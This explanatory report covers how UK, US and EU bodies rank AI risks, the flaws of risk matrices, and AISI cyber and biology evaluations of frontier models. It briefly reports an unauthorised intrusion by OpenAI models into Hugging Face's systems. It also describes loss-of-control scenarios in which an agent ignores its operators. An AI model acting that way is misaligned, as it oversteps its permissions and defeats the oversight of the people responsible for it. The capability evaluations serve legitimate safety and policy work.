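# How governments set priorities among AI risks: cyber, biological and other threats

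## The threats, the decision-makers and what it means to set priorities

Governments set priorities among AI risks when they decide how much money, staff and time to spend on each kind of harm that advanced AI may cause or worsen. These harms include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, political manipulation, and AI systems that escape human control. Officials dealt with most of these long before AI was capable enough to affect them. But a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can affect several of them at once, and every department concerned with one of them wants the same scarce experts.

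Governments have limited money and staff to spend on AI risks, so testers who work on software flaws have less time for virology. The threats they must choose between differ in likelihood, severity, speed and visibility. AI-assisted cyberattacks already happen, and companies can count the losses. A deliberate epidemic may never happen, but it could kill far more people than any ordinary cyberattack. An AI system that escaped its operators' control might do its damage within hours, while a campaign to manipulate voters could run for years without leaving damage that anyone can identify. These differences can't be measured in a common unit, so ministers have to use their judgement even when the facts are clear, which they usually are not.

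### The threat domains

A threat domain is a class of harm that government handles as one field. The cyber domain covers attacks on computers and on whatever depends on them. The British minister Liz Kendall described the main worry in an open letter in April 2026, after the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. She wrote that serious attacks used to depend on a few highly skilled criminals, but that AI models were becoming capable of the skilled work, Computer Weekly reported in *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. An attacker could plausibly use a model to find a flaw in software that many hospitals or banks share, then strike before they have installed a fix. Senators pointed out in a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published in November that testing and installing fixes across connected systems can take weeks or months.

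The biological and chemical domain covers the deliberate release of a pathogen or a toxic substance. Governments usually pair the two, although chemical agents do not spread from person to person. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two biological routes. A chatbot could give a novice guidance that once required a trained specialist. A biological design tool, which works on genetic sequences much as a chatbot works on text, could help a more capable group make a pathogen worse than the natural one. Uplift is the usual term for how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. It matters a great deal here because a lack of know-how has been part of the barrier. CSIS notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, with fewer than two dozen technical members, completed many of the steps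 towards a biological weapon in the 1990s but still failed.

Radiological and nuclear threats involve radioactive material or nuclear explosives. An AI system might help a group that had stolen such material to plan its use, or save a state some design work. Lack of information is probably a smaller part of the obstacle than it is in biology, because the material is scarce and governments guard it. Even a state can fail. According to CSIS, Saddam Hussein's Iraq spent around $10 billion on a nuclear weapons programme without getting a weapon.

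Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. It can cause harm without any malicious person being involved. For example, a company might give an AI agent (a model that takes actions through other software) a goal and wide access, and the agent might pursue the goal in a way nobody intended and keep going when its operators try to intervene. Small, related events have occurred. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, an ITPro article, reported OpenAI's admission that a combination of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI agents' intrusion was unauthorised, but it fell far short of a system that nobody could stop.

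Manipulation and political interference cover the use of AI by foreign states or domestic groups to change opinions or votes through deception. For example, a campaign could use AI to write a different false message for each voter. This is perhaps the hardest domain to measure, because honest politics also relies on persuasion.

This list is not settled. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has five priority threats, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*: cyberattacks, democratic instability, misalignment (AI systems whose aims differ from those their makers intended), loss of meaningful human control, and chemical and biological misuse. The institute separates misalignment from loss of control, which others treat as one threat, and does not list nuclear threats. These choices matter because a threat that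 is not listed separately is unlikely to get its own budget.

In most of these domains, AI makes an existing threat cheaper or faster to carry out, or puts it within reach of more people. Each of those threats already has a department with its own experts and habits, so any office for AI risk has to work across all of them. Loss of control has traditionally had no department responsible for it, but in Britain it seems to be coming under cyber policy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, proposed in October 2026 to address loss-of-control risks through amendments to a cyber security bill. This approach makes sense as long as the incidents are break-ins, but it would fit less well if an AI system with legitimate access made decisions that its owners could not reverse.

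### Who decides

Responsibility is spread over many bodies. The main ones are these.

| Function | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of government | The President; the National Security Council, his in-house body for security policy; the Office of the National Cyber Director | The Prime Minister; the National Security Council, a cabinet committee; an AI Taskforce at the centre of government | The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law; national governments remain responsible for national security |
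| AI models | CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by agreement with developers | AISI, the AI Security Institute, which tests models and researches safeguards | The EU AI Office, part of the Commission, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act |
| Cyber defence | CISA for civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure; the National Security Agency (NSA) for classified and military ones | The National Cyber Security Centre | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
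| Health and biodefence | The Department of Health and Human Services; the Energy Department's laboratories for expertise on weapons | The UK Health Security Agency; the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory | HERA, the Commission's authority for health emergencies |

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Its stated focus, according to its official NIST page, is "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It also works with other departments through a testing taskforce called TRAINS. NIST reports that more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

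AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, when the Prime Minister abolished the technology department that had housed it. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AI strategy moved with it, while powers over online safety and disinformation went to the culture and media department. The culture department also has the cyber minister, so cyber and political manipulation came under a different department from the one that tests the models.

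Neither AISI nor CAISI can stop a company from releasing a model. Both depend on access to models, which they can lose. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing American frontier models, and that AISI had resumed its tests by October. The EU AI Office has a stronger legal basis, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can fine those that do not.

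In Washington, the main decision-makers on AI change quickly. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, mapped them in June 2026 in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* and found the Treasury in a leading role that few observers would have predicted six months earlier. By October there was a new body above the departments, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI.

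### Five signs of a priority

Ministers call many things a priority. Five kinds of evidence help show what they mean: what a government names in its strategy, what it tests, what it regulates, what it funds, and whom it orders to act. A threat can rank high on one and low on another, as biological risk does in the United States.

Biological risk is a high priority in US strategy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could give people new ways to make harmful pathogens. In September 2026 several AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord. *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (Indian Defence News, 2026) reports that the accord commits them to safeguards against biological and chemical threats as well as cyber ones. Biological risk is also a fairly high priority in testing. CAISI has a chemical and biological team alongside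 its cyber team, and NIST describes its work as building benchmarks and evaluating effects on national security.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in the Federal Register in June 2026, does not mention biology or loss of control. In it, Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and told CISA to issue binding directives for defending civilian federal systems. He also gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark that measures only cyber capabilities. The NSA's director uses this benchmark to decide which models count as covered frontier models, to which developers can offer the government early access. A model with alarming biological skills but modest cyber skills would fall outside this category.

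This is not proof of neglect, because health and defence departments have standing duties in biodefence that an order on AI does not need to repeat. Horizon argues that the current agencies lead because frontier models first made a large difference in their field, and that a comparable shock in biology would give other offices a larger role. That may be right, but offices given that role only after a shock would have had less time to prepare for it.

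Funding is harder to interpret. CSIS pointed out that the administration had proposed cuts to NIST and CAISI, two bodies its own plan relied on for biological testing. Congress sets the final budgets, so a proposed cut shows what the administration wanted, not necessarily what the agencies lost. Even for cyber, the orders came before the funding. Trump made the June order subject to available appropriations and asked his budget office whether existing grant programmes had relevant funds that could go to AI tools for finding software flaws.

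American federal rules on biology mainly cover materials, and CSIS counted 63 agents and toxins on the principal control list. The June order explicitly creates no licensing requirement for even the most capable AI models. The European Union has gone furthest towards regulating the models themselves. Its code of practice of July 2025, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, specifies four systemic risks: misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The largest developers therefore have to address manipulation in Europe, although it is not among CAISI's three examples.

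Britain's approach to loss of control is similarly uneven. AISI made keeping AI under human control one of its research priorities in 2025, as UKAuthority reported in *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*, and by October 2026 the AI minister was speaking about it in public. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told ITPro that the October plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers. She said even the duty to report incidents was only under consideration and might fall on the operators of essential services instead of the AI companies. Infosecurity Magazine described the amendments as settled, but Polo's reading is safer until there is a text.

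Some of these signs are also hard for outsiders to see. The American benchmark is classified. In June 2026 Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter in which he raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If the reports are right, a threat could receive extensive testing with very little of it appearing in the public record.

Some of the five signs deserve more weight than others. Naming a threat is weak evidence of priority, because a strategy can easily name a dozen. Money and staff are better evidence, because whoever gives them to one threat has usually withheld them from another. Regulation is harder to interpret, because a government that is still finding out how serious a threat is would be sensible to test before it legislates. The absence of a rule may therefore reflect caution or ignorance as easily as a low ranking.

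### Attention, priority and preparedness

Attention is the time that officials, legislators and journalists spend on a threat. It tracks salience, which is how prominent an issue is in people's minds, whatever its actual size. The November letter from the Senate Commerce Committee is an example of attention alone, since it redirected no money and was not binding. The senators urged Clayton's task force to launch a national effort against AI-enabled cyber threats, and cited, among other things, serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by millions of websites. Stan reports that the task force had commissioned a broader study a month earlier, covering cyber risk, biosecurity and the control of AI models.

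Setting a priority means deciding which threat comes first when two compete for the same people or funds. A threat can be a priority even if it gets little attention. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published two pieces of biological research on 26 October 2026, including one on whether developers can make an open biological model safer by removing dangerous data before training. The institute was evidently still paying people to work on biology two weeks after a ministerial speech whose main commitments concerned cyberattacks and rogue AI agents.

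Preparedness is the ability to prevent a harm, or to detect it, contain it and recover from it. It depends on things like plans, legal authority and staff. In June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) received a proposed amendment that would require one federal department to write response plans for AI crises, including how it would coordinate with AI developers, and to look for gaps in its own legal authority and personnel. Making a risk a priority does not guarantee that the government is prepared for it. CISA has some of the heaviest duties under the June order, yet Horizon reports that the agency had lost about a third of its staff over the previous year and was on its third acting director.

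Preparedness is also easier to measure in some domains than in others. Narayan said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses in British government systems from 50 days to eight. No such figure exists for loss of control, where the Turing Institute regards the "kill switch" as a metaphor and not yet as proven engineering. A minister who wants measurable results therefore has a reason to spend on cyber, regardless of which threat is worse. But a rise in cyber spending does not by itself show that preparation for other threats has fallen, because the money may be new and some of the staff may never have worked on anything else.

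## How national risk assessments rank threats

The United Kingdom tries to score floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and cyberattacks on one scale in its classified National Security Risk Assessment. It publishes a version of the results as the National Risk Register. The two documents have shared a structure and method only since 2023. Officials leave anything they consider too sensitive out of the public version. The scores do not bind ministers, but departments use them to help decide which emergencies to plan for.

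### From a proposal to a score

The Cabinet Office first asks departments, the devolved governments, scientists and practitioners which risks belong in the assessment. Each risk then gets an owner, the department that handles the subject day to day, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Dame Angela Eagle, the security minister, defended this arrangement before a House of Lords committee in July 2026. The National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) records her argument that the people who know a sector best should plan for its emergencies, and that a separate agency would have to prepare for everything without specialist knowledge of anything. This argument works well for floods or fuel shortages but less well for loss of control over AI, which no department owned for a long time.

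The owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible version of the risk that leaves out extremes assessors think highly unlikely. In the 2026 scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, up to half the population falls ill with symptoms, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* describes a scenario for a cyberattack on a nuclear power station in which the operators shut down a generating site in a controlled way as a precaution, and the grid temporarily loses the site's supply.

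The choice of scenario can affect the ranking as much as the evidence does. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that an earlier edition grouped cyberattacks on infrastructure together and gave them a moderate impact score. That edition listed a total failure of the electricity grid separately and scored it as catastrophic, although a cyberattack might conceivably cause one. Someone who read only the cyber entry would have thought cyberattacks were a moderate threat.

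Next, the owner scores the scenario for likelihood and impact. The bands in the 2026 edition are these.

| Score | Chance of the scenario happening at least once in the period | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% | Catastrophic |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% | Minor |

The impact score covers seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international order. The score depends mainly on the most severe consequences, so a risk can reach the top band without killing many people. Assessors use data and modelling to estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards. For a deliberate attack, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, then express the result as a percentage, as the UK government's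 *National Risk Register* (2023) describes.

The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious risks, because malicious threats change faster. If an accident and an attack each have a 0.5% chance of happening in any one year, the accident has about a 2.5% chance over five years and scores 3, while the attack has just under a 1% chance over two years and scores 2. The government puts both kinds of risk on one scale so that readers can compare them, but a natural epidemic and a deliberate one with the same annual chance can get different scores. It is also unclear which period would suit an AI system that escaped its operators' control, since there might be no malicious person involved and the technology changes at least as quickly as terrorist threats do.

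Finally, panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, challenge the scores before the Cabinet Office plots them on a grid of likelihood against impact. Until recently, officials updated the whole assessment in large cycles. They now reassess individual risks more often, and the January 2025 register was the first to draw on this rolling process, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025).

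A risk can enter the classified assessment before it appears in the public one, as happened with the risk of a cyberattack on the police. In April 2026, the National Police Chiefs' Council told Parliament in its *Supplementary Written evidence* that officials were adding this risk to the classified assessment and that it was "not yet in the public version". It appeared in the public register that July. In the scenario, malware spreads through national and local police systems until forces have to stop using them. Officers lose intelligence and evidence. The worst disruption lasts several days, but rebuilding could take months.

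### AI in the register, 2023 to 2026

AI first appeared in the 2023 edition of the UK's National Risk Register. Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, wrote in the foreword that technologies such as AI brought opportunities and "a number of risks". The edition covered 89 risks in nine themes, and none of the risks had AI in its title. By 2025 the government was describing AI in the register as a chronic risk, its term for a long-running challenge that wears down the economy, security or way of life. Acute risks, by contrast, are discrete events that need an emergency response.

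In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, neither promised this nor ruled it out. In his written answer of 25 February, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said that AI was classed as a chronic risk and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had a separate AI risk register, which covered the full range of AI risks to the country, including loss-of-control scenarios. He gave no likelihood, impact score or response plan for them. The government had therefore identified the threat, but in one department's register, outside the system that ranks national risks such as floods and terrorism.

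The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy in July, and presumably took over the AI risk register too. If so, one department now runs both lists, and moving a scenario between them has become easier.

The next edition came out on 14 July 2026, three months after the release of Mythos had alarmed ministers about AI-assisted hacking. The government added seven risks and dropped one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, so the total rose from 89 to 95. Eight of the 95 are linked scenarios. Defence Online names five of the new risks: cyberattacks on data infrastructure, on water infrastructure and on police systems, a large digital failure, and interference in the democratic process. The government's own guide also mentions a non-malicious disruption of data infrastructure, serious disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas transmission network. That makes eight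 new risks, so the official count of seven probably combines two of them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the three new cyberattacks each have a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact. For an attack on data centres, this means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. A pandemic has the same likelihood score but a catastrophic impact. Britain's most formal comparison of threats therefore still put a pandemic well above these cyberattacks when cyber was getting most of the attention.

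The new risks that the government names do not include an AI-enabled biological attack or a loss of control over AI. In the guide, the government says it monitors how AI affects the risks in the register, and gives the example that AI makes cyberattacks faster, more efficient and easier to launch. The Cabinet Office's progress report on resilience, published the same day, covers AI's effects on jobs, the economy and social trust, along with cyberattacks and deepfakes. When the Lords committee questioned Eagle two days later, a peer asked about cyber risk enhanced by AI, but nobody raised AI-enabled biological attacks or loss of control.

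Britain did have plans for a biological attack. The register already had three entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, which the government counts among the most significant risks. On the 2026 grid, one of the three is rated catastrophic in impact but less likely than a pandemic. An attack using a pathogen made with the help of AI would presumably fall under one of these entries. Defence Online reports that the government is spending £1.83 billion on a network of biosecurity centres. The register has no equivalent entry for loss of control of AI. The nearest may be the new "digital resilience failure", but officials based it on the global IT outage of July 2024, which did not involve an AI system resisting attempts to fix the problem.

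Mythos probably contributed less to the prominence of cyber in this edition than the date suggests. The guide attributes the digital failure risk to lessons from the 2024 outage and the water risk to reported attacks on that sector. Other entries have also followed events. The government added severe space weather in 2012 after the eruptions in Iceland two years earlier, according to the Cabinet Office's *Solar Events* (2025). But the register also includes a nuclear miscalculation between other countries and a pandemic from a pathogen nobody has yet identified, so the lack of a precedent alone would not exclude a scenario in which people lose control of an AI system.

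### What a chronic risk does not get

Governments treat a threat differently depending on which of the two classes it falls into. An acute risk gets a scenario, two scores, a place on the risk grid and a list of the capabilities that responders would need, such as the ability to restore the electricity grid in the nuclear example. Civil servants can check whether these capabilities exist and test them in exercises.

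The UK government assesses chronic risks through a different process. It published its first *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025, covering 26 risks in seven themes. The 26 include AI, changes in cyber threats, disinformation and the expansion of engineering biology, so dangers that AI might worsen are spread over at least four entries. According to the analysis, estimates of probability and impact work less well for problems that are systemic and have no clear end. The analysis therefore describes the current state of each risk, explores possible futures and maps how the risk might interact with others.

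Classifying a threat as a chronic risk makes sense for something like an ageing population, which develops gradually, but only partly for AI. AI could slowly erode people's skills or their trust in public information, but an AI agent could also break out of a company's systems and start damaging other systems, and someone would have to decide within hours which networks to disconnect. Classifying all AI risks as chronic makes it easy to overlook such emergencies.

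The analysis also commits the government to very little. Its measures are examples, and officials note that they may not represent current policy. Officials call the analysis a snapshot and plan a new edition before the end of the Parliament, which could be several years away. AI agents have changed a good deal since July 2025.

Whenever officials update the register, the owners of acute risks must show how chronic risks, including AI, could cause or worsen them. The owner of the entries on biological attack should therefore consider whether AI has made attackers more capable. This useful rule may be the best argument against creating separate AI entries, since a terrorist attack is still a terrorist attack if the attacker used AI. However, the rule works only for threats that already have an acute entry, so it does not require any owner to consider loss of control, which has none.

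### The faults of risk matrices

Companies and governments widely use risk matrices, which are grids that plot likelihood against impact. The best-known criticism of them comes from the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than one in ten. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one. Cox also found that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when severe events tend to be rare and mild ones common.

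A risk matrix can put threats of very different severity in the same cell, which matters most for AI in the top impact band. Suppose that band starts at 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit. An event that would kill 1,500 people and one that would kill 1.5 million go in the same cell if each has a 1% chance of happening in the assessment period. Multiplying deaths by probability gives 15 expected deaths for the first and 15,000 for the second.

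The likelihood bands add a smaller distortion. The top of the 0.2% to 1% band is five times the bottom. If the smaller event were at the bottom of the band and the larger one at the top, the expected deaths would be 3 and 15,000, and both events would still fall in the same cell.

The grid can also rank threats in the wrong order. An event with a 10% chance of killing 1,500 people scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, while one with a 0.5% chance of killing 1.5 million scores 2 and 5. The second event's expected deaths are 7,500, 50 times the first's 150, yet the first looks clearly worse on the grid. Routine cyberattacks and deliberate epidemics probably differ in roughly this way.

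Something similar may be happening in the actual register. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from BCI, a professional body for people who plan for business disruption, lists a pandemic and a failure of the water supply as the two most severe risks in the register's 2026 edition. Both are rated as catastrophic in impact and 5–25% likely. Officials raised the impact score for water after finding that essential services would suffer much more than they had thought. The higher score may well be right, but a water failure that left several cities without water for weeks would still probably kill far fewer people than a pandemic that made half the population ill.

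A matrix can also hide large changes in likelihood, which is a problem when assessing whether AI is making a threat worse. If AI raised the probability of a biological attack within two years from 0.24% to 0.96%, the attack would be four times as likely, but its likelihood score would still be 2. A much smaller increase, from 0.9% to 1.1%, would move another risk up a band.

Cox's third objection, the most important for setting priorities, is that a risk's rating does not show how much the risk could be reduced or what that would cost. A government could face a severe threat that it can do almost nothing about and a moderate one that it could halve cheaply. The positions of the two threats on a grid are therefore not enough to decide how to divide a budget between them.

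### Why planners keep using them

Planners can reasonably reply that they do not use the matrix to divide a budget. The 2023 register describes the national assessment as a set of representative risks that can support planning for common consequences. Hospitals fill up in a pandemic whether the pathogen came from an animal, a laboratory or a terrorist using an AI model, and a health service that can cope with one of these pandemics can probably cope with much of what the others would bring. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether every conceivable cause has its own entry, as long as the list includes something that would strain each important service.

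Expected deaths are also an imperfect measure, because comparing 150 with 7,500 requires knowing the probabilities, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that terrorists will release an engineered pathogen in the next two years. A wide probability band at least makes that uncertainty clear. Officials from the health, energy and security departments can also agree on a band in a meeting, whereas they might never agree on whether the figure is 0.3% or 0.6%.

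The government has also tried to fix some of the faults. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method and, in *Building resilience*, urged the government to focus on impact, explore how risks depend on one another and consider a range of scenarios. The register now includes linked scenarios, and at each update officials look for risks that could occur together, as a minister told Parliament in the Cabinet Office's *National Security* (2026). The UK Health Security Agency also publishes a more detailed assessment of health threats over five years, the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which can distinguish between dangers that the national risk grid groups together.

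The argument from common consequences is strong for responding to biological outbreaks but weaker for preventing them. A stockpile of protective equipment is useful whatever caused the outbreak, but it does not stop an AI model from helping someone start one. The argument nearly fails for loss of control. Some of the consequences would be familiar, such as power cuts and phone outages, but the response would also need people who could find copies of an AI system on other people's computers and shut them down. A government preparing only for floods and pandemics would have no reason to train such people.

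It is also unclear how much the ranking influences preparation. NHS England's *Risk management* reports that in March 2026 the board asked how its preparedness work matched its own risk registers, because cyber was on the strategic register and a pandemic was not. The board was told that emergency planners follow the national register, while the organisation's registers cover risks to NHS England itself. The gap between ranking and preparation is wider outside government. BCI found that only just over 40% of organisations consult country or industry risk registers when they look for emerging threats. Only 3.4% of the practitioners it surveyed named a pandemic as a top concern for the next five to ten years, despite its high score in the national register, while many worried about cyber security and AI.

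### The American approach

The United States has ranked its national risks less regularly. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security led a Strategic National Risk Assessment to support a presidential directive on preparedness. It compared 23 kinds of event by how often they might occur and how much harm they might do. The list included a pandemic, biological and nuclear terrorism and two kinds of cyberattack, but not AI. Officials used the detailed results, which were classified, to decide which capabilities the country needed.

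In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. The act requires an assessment of threats that could set back civilisation or cause human extinction over the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to RAND, a research organisation, which published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024. It covers six threats: AI, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. RAND treated AI partly as a threat in itself and partly as something that could make other threats worse, including pandemics and nuclear war.

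This assessment improves on the British register by looking 30 years ahead instead of two or five, and by starting with the extreme cases that a reasonable worst-case scenario leaves out. It does not hide a threat that might kill 1.5 million people, or everyone, in an open-ended band. But it gives no department a specific event to prepare for next year. The act tried to address this by also requiring a strategy for catastrophic incidents and an exercise to test it.

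In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to develop, within 240 days, a National Risk Register that would quantify natural and malicious risks to national infrastructure and inform federal budget priorities. This would tie the ranking to spending more directly than the British system does. But a register built around infrastructure suits cyberattacks better than pathogens, which can kill many people without damaging any infrastructure.

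Congress also receives an annual threat assessment from the intelligence agencies. In the March 2026 edition, ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates those agencies, described threats to the American homeland first, then the rest by type and region. Defense One (2026) reported that the assessment contained a special warning about autonomous weapons, and that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators about an extortion operation that used an AI tool against hospitals, emergency services and governments. Defense One found no meaningful mention of AI in election interference or disinformation, which had drawn much comment at the equivalent hearing in 2024. Four months later, Britain added interference in democracy to its register. The technology for deceiving voters had not become less capable in the meantime, so the difference between the two countries probably reflects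 their politics more than the threat.

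## What tests and expert judgement say about each threat

Officials who score AI threats rely mainly on tests of AI models and specialists' opinions, and both are more informative about some threats than others. Testers can let a model attack a simulated company network and see whether it gets in. Nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment for an epidemic, so biologists measure things that probably correlate with the danger, such as exam scores and success at harmless laboratory work. Researchers have not yet agreed on what to measure for loss of control.

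### Cyber: tests that resemble the harm

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking puzzles of graded difficulty. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which AISI tested a year later, succeeded 73% of the time. Each puzzle tests a single skill, whereas a real attack may need dozens of steps in the right order. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

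In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems without human help once it had access to the network. A month later AISI reported six successes in ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had also become the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

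Ten attempts is a small sample, so luck may explain some of the improvement between April and May. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and six in ten with one between about 26% and 88%. However, the exact rate matters less if an attacker can try repeatedly. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, though on a real network the early failures might alert the defenders.

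AISI also estimates how fast models are improving by tracking their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months at 80% reliability. At the earlier rate the horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year, and at the later rate almost sixfold.

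Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. AISI said it could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend, and its tests were becoming too easy to settle the question. Both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks, even though AISI limited how much text they could process on each one. Without that limit, they would have succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a reliable horizon, Help Net Security reports.

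AISI responded by building harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The network had stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, had succeeded in all 12 attempts to take over the part of the network it was told to target, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours. The median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

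AISI listed many reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's standard protections. A network configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and no human defenders were there to notice the intrusion. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

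These caveats concern how well the simulation matches a real network. Even with them, there is little doubt that the models can break into computers, which is the harm that ministers worry about. AISI's results can't provide a likelihood score for a national risk assessment, because likelihood depends on how many attackers get hold of such a model with its safeguards removed, what they choose to attack and how quickly defenders improve. AISI also tested what an AI system can do alone and did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so its results are limited evidence of uplift.

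### Biology: tests that stand in for the harm

To cause biological harm, someone has to obtain materials, use equipment and notice when an experiment is going wrong. Most tests leave out this physical work and consist of questions instead. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 difficult questions about fixing failed experiments, written by SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

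Novices who took the test with AI help scored 28%, better than the experts but only about half of what the models scored alone. The novices evidently often failed to get correct answers from the models or to recognise them as correct. In a wider study, described in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices attempted eight sets of computer-based tasks related to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The benefit may be much smaller in a physical laboratory, according to the review.

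SecureBio combines several such tests into one number, the Bio Capabilities Index. The tests cover skills such as solving laboratory problems and writing code to run laboratory machines. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that scores have clearly risen over successive generations of models. Some newer models score lower than older ones from the same family because their makers have trained them to refuse risky requests. A lower score can therefore reflect better safeguards without any loss of skill, and the model would show that skill again if somebody removed the safeguards.

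A larger difficulty is knowing which score should worry a government. A model that takes over a simulated network has clearly crossed a threshold. SecureBio expects no such threshold in biology, only a gradual increase in how much models help people obtain or modify dangerous organisms. An index can show that this year's models are better than last year's without showing that more people could now cause an epidemic.

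### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers have to test people in a laboratory to find out whether high scores translate into practical ability, and few have done so. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an attempt at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience carried out a basic procedure with AI help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier hands-on studies as very short or as pilots with ten people or fewer. For their own trial, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks modelled on the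 work needed to produce a virus. The models' safety filters were switched off, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

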